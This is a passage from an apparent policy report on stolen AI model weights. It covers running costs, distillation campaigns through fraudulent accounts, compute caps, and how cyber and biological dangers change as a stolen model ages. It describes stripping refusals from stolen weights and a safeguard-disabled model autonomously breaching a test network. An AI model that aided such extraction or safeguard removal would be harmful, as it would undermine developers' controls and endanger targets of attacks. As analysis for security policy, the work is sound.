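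Ord and Scher therefore disagree less than it seems. Ord's claim is about thieves who want to use a model on the scale of a commercial service, and for them inference is the main expense. Suppose a government conducting surveillance wants a model to read 10,000 tokens a day from each of 10 million people. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, reading those 100 billion tokens would cost $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year. Many states but very few criminal groups could pay that.

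### Old weights on cheaper chips

The cost of running a stolen model keeps falling after the theft, so people who couldn't use the weights at first may be able to use them later. But the holder gets only part of the yearly 5 to 10 times fall in the cost of reaching a given score, because much of that fall comes from newer, smaller models. Cheaper chips and better software for running models lower the holder's costs, but improvements in how other people train their models don't make the stolen one any smaller.

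Cheaper chips alone only slowly reduce the cost of running a stolen model. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or a factor of about 1.4. If one copy needs $250,000 of chips today, the cost would take about thirteen years to fall to $2,500, the price of a gaming card. The cost of a given level of capability falls faster, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, so it drops by the same proportion in two to three years.

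Other improvements also make models cheaper to run. Epoch AI's price records show that the price of renting Llama 2-13B fell from 35 to 22 cents per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024, though competition between hosting companies probably caused some of the drop. New chips are also getting better at running models faster than their raw speed is increasing. By Epoch AI's count, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

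Most poorer actors will therefore get an old capability from a newer free model before they could afford to run the old stolen one. The old weights remain important if they contain a dangerous ability that developers have kept out of every model published since. Anyone who needs that ability only for an afternoon can already rent the chips, and the number of people who can afford to use the weights heavily will keep growing as long as copies circulate.

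## Can rivals reach the same capability without stealing the weights?

Chinese and open-weight developers have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, and as far as outsiders know they did it without stealing weights. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how a developer can make up for missing compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of the leaders' models.

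An efficiency gain narrows the gap between a smaller developer and the leader only if it helps the smaller developer more. But a gain they share still makes it cheaper for everyone to reach a given level of capability.

### Inventing better methods

Limited resources give small developers a reason to be inventive. DeepSeek's researchers devised a way to shrink the memory a model needs for long texts, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A leading developer may also be more cautious, because a risky idea that fails in a very large training run wastes a lot of money.

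Epoch AI thinks that if invention favours anyone, it favours the leaders. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, and the leaders can run more of them at larger scale. Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. The leaders can also afford to pay staff more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for the cost of living.

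OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, and OpenAI built the first reasoning model. This is also some evidence that developing new methods requires a leader's compute, but the two companies may not have needed that much to come up with these ideas.

### Copying what the leaders do

A rival can skip many of the experiments that failed for the first developer. Researchers change jobs, gossip, and work backwards from whatever a developer makes public. Sometimes just learning that something is possible makes other developers try hard to do it.

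Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Within seven months of its appearance, a small academic team had built a similar but less accurate program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the exact architecture or the training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day that RoseTTAFold came out. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half the training compute.

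Developers copied reasoning models faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. It has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true delays were longer.

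R1 may not be purely an example of copying an idea, either. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models. If R1 benefited from those outputs, some of its savings came from distillation.

Copying the leaders' methods probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they have to work out a lot for themselves despite copying. The leaders also copy, by reading the open developers' papers and hiring researchers from smaller laboratories.

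This two-way exchange greatly affects how much compute a given capability requires, even if it doesn't change how developers rank. It helps explain why, in the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score about 3.5-fold a year.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives a strong model (the teacher) many tasks that require the skill it wants to reproduce, and collects the answers, often with the reasoning written out. It then trains its own model (the student) to predict those answers token by token. The teacher may have learned to solve such problems through extensive trial and error, but the student is trained only on the finished solutions. Developers can also use the teacher to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning or to grade the student's attempts.

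In the original version of the technique, the student learns from the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token. If the teacher gives "big" 50% and "large" 45%, the student learns that either word would do. A customer who rents access to a model usually sees only the word it picked, which carries less information. Someone with the weights can see all the probabilities.

A model doesn't need many examples to learn from a stronger one if it is already well pre-trained. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Alibaba had pre-trained the largest Qwen2.5 model on 18 trillion tokens, about 4,500 times as many.

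The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for these students. The compute column is a rough comparison with Epoch's estimate for R1, based on the assumption that Alibaba trained every size on 18 trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training compute, relative to R1 | AIME (hard mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 100% | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
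| Qwen student | 32 billion | 86% | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 38% | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 19% | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 4% | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student took nearly as much training compute as R1, so distillation saved its makers little more than the compute for R1's reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter student took about a fifth as much. It scored 95% as high as R1 on the easier mathematics test, but only 70% as high on the harder one. On the four-option science questions, the smallest student did little better than the 25% expected from guessing.

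How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on the science questions and by orders of magnitude on the easier mathematics.

There is less evidence about broad ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it contributed at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. The mini models do much worse on some other tests.

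Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation is the only one of the three routes that clearly helps developers with little compute more than it helps the leaders.

A developer that wants only one narrow ability can save much more. This case is more worrying for proliferation, because a group planning a particular attack doesn't need an all-round model. Some harmful abilities may cost more to transfer, though. Help with a biological weapon probably depends on a lot of scientific knowledge, which makes it more like the science questions than the easier mathematics.

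### What a student does not learn

Small student models are bad at storing facts. OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests of factual recall, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size kept the same broad abilities.

Imitation also seems a poor substitute for practice. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argues that a model needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to reason well in many settings. A follower therefore still has to build the practice tasks and pay for the training.

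Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that student models are unlikely to keep their teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, since a developer chooses which answers to train on and has no particular reason to include refusals. But the student may still lack some of the teacher's dangerous abilities. If the teacher refused to answer questions about pathogens, its outputs contain few answers for a student to learn from. Theft has an advantage over distillation here, because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing.

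### The disputes of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from Claude, mainly in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators, calling the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. Reuters obtained the letter, which Freifeld (2026) described in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. By September the figure had grown again, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

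Anthropic counts exchanges, each a request and Claude's response. The last column shows the equivalent in tokens, assuming 10,000 per exchange, a figure Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 billion |
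| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures shouldn't be added together. The conversion to tokens is also very rough. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange would make every total ten times smaller.

Even so, the companies differ. DeepSeek's exchanges come to less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, so Claude's outputs can have contributed only modestly to its progress. MiniMax's come to more than thirty times that amount, a quantity Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. MiniMax also seems to have wanted to distil from the newest model. When Anthropic released a new one during the campaign, it saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

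The US government soon made the same accusation. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

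The advisory contains at least one important mistake. It lists the American models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of that September. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but that wouldn't fit the dates they give either.

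The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. This is possible, but the data can only have entered late in K3's training, because Fable 5 went on general release on 9 June and K3 followed in July. Freifeld reports that Anthropic disabled access to Fable 5 worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. Data from Fable 5 might have refined K3, but it can't explain most of what K3 can do.

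China rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. A longer Chinese version, *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), adds a complaint that some American developers abuse their market position by imposing broad regional restrictions on users. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry also dismissed the accusations as smears.

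The accused companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June, and had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, who once headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". After the State Department told American diplomats in a cable to raise the subject abroad, TechRadar noted an earlier denial from the Chinese embassy in Washington, which said that Beijing takes intellectual property seriously.

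The two governments disagree more about whether distillation is legitimate than about whether it happens. China's commerce ministry defended distillation and did not deny that Chinese companies distill American models. Anthropic also calls distillation generally legitimate, but objects to competitors using fake accounts to do it in breach of its terms.

It is still unclear how much the practice helped. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends "in significant part" on American models, but its counts of what they took don't measure how much their models improved. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, and uses the argument to support limits on chip exports to China. Some analysts look for evidence by comparing the words and phrases each model overuses. Their results could mean that DeepSeek switched from using OpenAI's outputs to using those of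 Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give these results.

The agencies' word "core" seems too strong. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, over twenty times the largest estimate in the table. A several-fold saving is more plausible and still large enough to matter.

### Would withholding models slow the fall in cost?

Part of the fall in compute measured by catch-up rates is a one-off gain from distillation, because the followers had a stronger model to learn from and the leader did not. Followers would lose this gain if the leaders stopped giving them access to their models.

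The possible delay is easy to estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that distillation cuts the compute for a capability by a factor of four. Without it, followers have to wait until other improvements have cut the compute by the same factor. If those improvements are worth a factor of r a year, the wait is

ln(4) / ln(r) years,

which is about 15 months at an r of 3 and ten months at an r of 5. This r has to be lower than the measured catch-up rate, which already includes some distillation. If compute fell tenfold in the first year after a model's release and distillation accounted for four of that ten, everything else accounted for only 2.5. At that rate the wait would be a year and a half.

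In practice, withholding would probably gain less time. A follower that can't use the best model can still learn from the second best. Other leading developers would have to withhold their models too, since anyone could learn from a single comparable model that was on general sale or released with open weights. A developer that keeps its largest model private but sells a small model distilled from it also exposes part of what the large one learned.

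Withholding would also not stop the leaders from distilling their own models, which Anthropic says frontier developers do routinely to make cheaper versions for customers. Some of the models that set records for low training compute come from the leaders themselves, so those records could keep falling while outsiders fell further behind. The rate at which outsiders reduce the training compute they need is therefore the more relevant measure for proliferation.

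Withholding a model would cost its developer sales, and the delay would end whenever the developer changed its mind. But withholding is one of the few steps a developer can take alone that affects both the open-weight lag and the catch-up rate.

### Would limits on compute slow the research?

Better methods would keep cutting costs even if distillation stopped. Researchers need compute to find those methods, so limiting compute might slow them down. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on past discoveries.

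Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they built on. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the original paper and noted how powerful the hardware was. He then checked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various caps on compute or hardware power.

Even a strict limit on compute, set at either the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the improvements. Renting eight H100s costs $24 an hour, at $3 per chip. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and the researchers only had to check that they ran well on enough chips.

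Caps may have more effect in future. Among improvements that did need training runs, the compute used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and around 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level might slow research, but it would also be only a hundredth to a tenth of the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

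These discoveries took more compute than Barnett's figures show, because the figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. He also had no data on the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and he did not study post-training, where much of the recent progress has happened. But researchers under a cap could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner or let a few chips run for longer, so a real cap might rule out fewer than half of these discoveries.

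A count of improvements also treats a small one and a huge one alike. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked at how much each was worth. They distinguish compute-dependent advances, which mostly pay off in large training runs, from compute-independent ones, which help at any size. By their estimates the biggest gains depend on compute:

| Advance | Saving in training compute | Depends on large scale? |
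|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20–50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts (uses part of the network for each token) | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some of the earlier text) | 5–7× | Yes |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to encode word order) | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in the network at a steady size) | 1.7× | No |

They tested some of these on two small models, with 50 million and 110 million weights. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and a faster implementation of the Transformer's attention step together made training 3.5 times as efficient in the smaller model but only 1.8 times as efficient in the larger one, which doesn't fit well with the label "compute-independent". Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed in the smaller model and made almost no difference in the larger. That fits the theory, but neither model was big enough to show a benefit.

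The two studies together suggest that discovering a big idea takes much less compute than benefiting from it. The Transformer heads the list of compute-dependent advances, yet by Barnett's count its inventors used a single machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. A cap on research compute would not have stopped them, though a cap on training runs would have kept everyone from getting most of the benefit.

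Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits can slow progress but not stop it, because some improvements work at any scale. Costs would fall even more slowly if developers also published less, since followers would have to rediscover each improvement. Some researchers propose restricting the research itself.

### Stolen secrets compared with stolen weights

A spy inside an AI developer might steal its research notes instead of its weights, or steal both. The two kinds of theft save compute in different ways.

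Stealing weights provides one model immediately and avoids paying for its final training run. Research secrets make every later training run cheaper and can also save much of the compute used for experiments. The saving on experiments could be the larger one, since final training runs used only an estimated tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Stolen training methods are of little use to an actor without chips. If the cost of matching a model falls tenfold each year, a company that can spend a hundredth of the original cost must wait 24 months to train a match. Stolen methods that make its training four times as efficient would shorten the wait to about 17 months. But if an equally good open-weight model appears after six months, the company gets the capability then even without the stolen methods, whereas stolen weights would have provided it six months earlier. A group that wants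 to commit one specific harmful act therefore has more reason to steal the weights.

Suppose a state with large computing clusters has a quarter of the leader's compute and methods a quarter as efficient, which puts it sixteenfold behind overall. Stolen weights would give it a better model this year, but not the methods to train the next one. Getting the leader's methods would cut the gap to fourfold for its next model and later ones, as long as the state could not have found those methods itself and the leader did not pull ahead with newer ones.

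Secrets also go out of date. RoseTTAFold and the models that followed o1 suggest that competent researchers can work out the main idea behind a breakthrough within months, sometimes with less compute than the original. Details that a developer never reveals may last longer. The Mertens study found large differences in efficiency between developers, which suggests that such details are valuable, but it found similarly large differences within single companies, so know-how probably isn't the whole explanation.

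For a well-equipped rival, weights are probably worth more than research secrets in the first few months but less over several years. A rival with both would do better still. It could use the stolen model as a teacher, with access to all of its output probabilities and no risk of the developer cutting off the account. It could then use the stolen methods to train a student that might eventually surpass the teacher.

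## Which dangers shrink as a stolen model ages, and which do not?

A state that uses a stolen model to train its successor is trying to keep up with the leading developers. Many of the harms people fear from a stolen model don't require keeping up. For example, a gang that wants to break into a hospital's computers only needs a model good enough to get past that hospital's defenses. Better models elsewhere don't hinder the gang unless the hospital, or someone who protects it, uses one.

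### Rank and fixed ability

A stolen model's ability stays roughly the same after the theft, leaving aside further training and better tools. A harm depends on rank if the thief's chance of success depends on the difference in ability between the stolen model and the model that the opponent uses. The stolen copy becomes less useful for such harms as opponents' models improve. A harm is absolute if it requires only that the stolen model have the level of ability that the task demands. If that level never changes, the age of the copy doesn't matter. For example, a model that could write a convincing fraudulent email in 2024 can still write one now.

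These definitions are simplified, and most real cases fall between them because θ can change. A hospital that improves its defences raises θ for anyone attacking it. A stolen copy then stays dangerous until θ exceeds a, which might take anywhere from weeks to decades, depending on the target.

### Military and commercial rivalry

Where success depends on outperforming rivals, a stolen model is worth most on the day of the theft and loses value as those rivals move to newer models. Companies that sell AI compete to rank above each other, since customers can easily switch to a better model. Pilz and colleagues describe other fields where a small lead brings a large reward. In law, each side tries to defeat the other's argument, and in entertainment, competitors fight over a fixed amount of attention.

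In war, the value of a stolen model depends on how it compares with the model the opponent has put into service. That model may be well behind the frontier, because armies tend to buy and approve new systems slowly. If one side still plans operations with an eighteen-month-old model, an enemy with a stolen model that is only a year old could have the better one. A stolen model may therefore keep its military value for longer than one would expect from its distance behind the frontier.

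A stolen model's age matters little when a state uses it for something that doesn't involve competing with an opponent, as long as the model does the task well enough. For example, a government that uses one to read its citizens' messages is mostly watching people who have no AI working against it.

### Using the leaders' models for defence

Pilz and colleagues argue that the leading developers could use their advantage to protect everyone else. By the time a weaker actor has a dangerous capability, the leader has a better model and can use it to search for the weaknesses that the weaker actor would exploit. The paper's main example is software that finds vulnerabilities before attackers do, and another is automatic detection of disinformation. Leaders could keep this advantage even if models stopped improving, because a leader with more chips can run more copies or faster ones.

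A theft removes part of the defender's advantage for a while. At first, the thief has the leader's model, and the defender is ahead only in the number of copies it can run. The defender's advantage returns as newer models appear, so this danger shrinks as the stolen model ages.

Whether a danger shrinks also depends on whether that kind of attack favours the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when both sides invest more. The effect varied a great deal between military scenarios. In their models of ground invasions and of attacks through software flaws, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Pilz and colleagues give missiles as an example of a technology that probably favours attack.

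To see why this could happen with software, suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them independently, and the defender publishes a fix for every flaw it finds.

| Attacker finds | Defender finds | Flaws the attacker can use if the owner installs fixes | If the owner does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 9 | 90 |
| 99 | 99 | 1 | 99 |
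| 50 | 90 | 5 | 50 |

When the attacker and defender each search only a little for flaws, they mostly find different ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. But once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly everything the attacker finds.

The bottom row represents an ageing stolen model. The attacker still finds 50 flaws, but a defender with a newer model finds 90 instead of 50, so the number of usable flaws drops from 25 to five. In practice it would probably drop further, because a newer model is likely to find most of the flaws an older one can. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and if the system's owner never installs the fixes, all 50 remain usable however good the defender's model is.

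### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, bears directly on θ. It describes Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the institute has built. No model had completed the attack on an earlier, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

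Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. The institute then had three OpenAI models attack it without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
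|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

For this network, θ lies between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A thief with Sol would probably have failed to get in, while one with either Astra model could expect to succeed. The jump was large on other tests too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges built around real systems, compared with 34 for Sol.

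According to Constantin, besides running known hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. The institute said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical". OpenAI reserves that rating for models that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

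The test made the attack easier than it would be in a real company. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. A company with alert staff and a newer model monitoring the network could have a much higher θ. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version, so the result is a fairly good guide to what a thief could do after removing them, but a poor guide to what ordinary customers can do.

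If a real company left a network like this unchanged until 2030, a stolen copy of GPT-6 Astra could still break into it. The NCSC responded on the day of the result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that progress in AI changes their risk calculation.

Defenders can use the same skills. In July, the AI Security Institute described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to look for mistakes in a test version of its research platform. The staff found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

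### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts how two flaws that had been in it for more than a decade became an emergency. Researchers noticed several worrying bugs in 2024, but they weren't fixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, wrote code that could exploit them. The team told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. The foundation spent months getting fixes to the largest hosting companies before it released them to the public on 21 October.

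OpenAI said that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. This seems right for most attackers, but not all. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the public fixes. Whittaker suggests that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

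The mass break-ins that many people feared did not happen. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* on 22 October that attackers had made millions of attempts, but that German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. A few days later, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of successful attacks only on decoy servers. By 3 December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

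The outcome was probably quiet both because the big hosting companies had the fixes early and because the flaws were very hard to exploit. Sanabria thought that none of the public attack code worked, while Calif and another security firm, Trail of Bits, had working versions and kept them private. The case is encouraging for defenders, but because the flaws were so hard to exploit, it doesn't prove that better models will always keep defenders ahead of attackers.

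Many machines never got the fix, and Whittaker wrote at the end of October that a lot of the internet was still vulnerable. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5 but none for 8.1 or older. Sanabria notes that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment, although these are a low risk unless outsiders can reach them. Machines that nobody updates stay exposed to any model that can exploit the flaws. An attacker may eventually not need a model, because working attack code is a small file that anyone can copy once somebody publishes it.

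Publishing a fix can help someone with an old model. An attacker can compare the program before and after the fix to see what was wrong, which takes less skill than finding the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers did this with a free model when they built attacks on Firefox from published fixes. An attacker might therefore use a stolen model to exploit flaws that only a newer model could find, on any machine that has not yet been updated.

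### Attacks that don't need a new model

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in September, with no comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still expected AI-assisted attacks to grow, because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Over the summer, models from four American developers had reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

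Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave a similar warning in November. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month. Horne said the danger came from weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", not from new methods of attack.

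By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says that the attackers combined hacking software made for testing defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. They exploited no new weaknesses. Attackers may have used AI in some attacks they would have made anyway, so the total number of attacks could have risen by less than the number that used AI.

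These attackers did not need a stolen frontier model. For a badly maintained network, θ is already below what free models can do, so a theft would add little to the danger. A stolen model matters more for targets that are too well defended for free models but not yet protected by the newest ones. Attackers with free models can reach those targets once the open-weight lag in hacking has passed, unless the owners improve their defences first. In July, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that most assessments expected China to match the new hacking models in slightly less than a year, if it hadn't already.

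Defenders may also be unable to afford the best AI for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can choose one part to attack (*Tipping the Scales*, 2025). The Zero Energy result suggests that finding weaknesses may not be the main expense. At $168 a run, a government could test 1,000 such networks for $168,000 each time a new model came out. It would then have to get 1,000 organisations to fix what the tests found, which takes staff, interrupts services and sometimes means replacing old equipment.

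### Biological misuse

A better model in the defender's hands helps less against a biological attack than against a cyberattack, because software makers can send a fix to millions of computers in a day and nobody can do that for people's immune systems. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a fairly good protein model. Even a much more capable model might not easily find a cure.

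A cure would also have to be tested and manufactured once it was found. Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorise it until December. Testing and manufacturing took up the rest of the year. A model that had produced the design instantly would have saved only those few days. AI might speed up some of the later steps, but people still have to recruit volunteers, wait for results and build factories.

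Companies that make DNA to order can prevent some attacks by checking whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. A newer model might improve these checks, but only at companies that screen their orders. θ therefore rises slowly for biological misuse, and a stolen model that exceeds it could remain dangerous for many years.

How much a model helps somebody without training is less clear. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted practical tasks related to work with viruses. Four of the 77 people who could use both language models and the internet completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

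People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

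An older experiment tested knowledge instead of practical skill. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered written questions, some with GPT-4 and some with only the internet. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

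Both studies used models that are now old, and neither can rule out a moderate effect. They suggest that a model stolen in mid-2025 would not have turned most novices into capable virologists, but they provide much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A thief who had the weights could soon get around those safeguards.

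Some of the danger may also come from models that take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that an early version of AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Many laboratories could train specialised biological models of that size, so protecting frontier weights would not stop them from spreading.

### Skills, materials and organisation

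People who think the danger is smaller reply that an attacker needs much more than a model. Biological work takes practical skill, equipment, materials that suppliers may refuse to sell, and a group that can keep a secret for months. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet as far as anyone knows, its attempts to use biological weapons hurt nobody. It later killed 13 people with a chemical weapon on the Tokyo underground. The trial of novices also supports this reply, because about 94% of participants failed to complete the main sequence with or without AI.

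The people with the most to learn from a model are also the least able to use what it teaches them. A state weapons programme has the staff and equipment, but it already knows much of what the model could tell it. The greatest danger probably comes from someone in between, such as a small group with one or two trained biologists. In OpenAI's study, the biologists gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, which fits this view, but the difference could easily be chance.

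The reply is much weaker for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra carried out the whole attack on Zero Energy, so the person who started it would have needed little skill and no special materials. Criminals still need organisation to collect a ransom or use stolen data, but many groups already have that. The difficulty of exploiting the PHP flaws protected people in October, but that protection lasts only until more attackers have a model that can do it.

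In biology, these other limits can also weaken while the stolen file stays the same. Laboratory services might get cheaper, or robots might take over some of the work that now needs skilled people. A model that was little use to an attacker when it was stolen could then become more dangerous with age, even as it fell far behind the frontier.

### AI research

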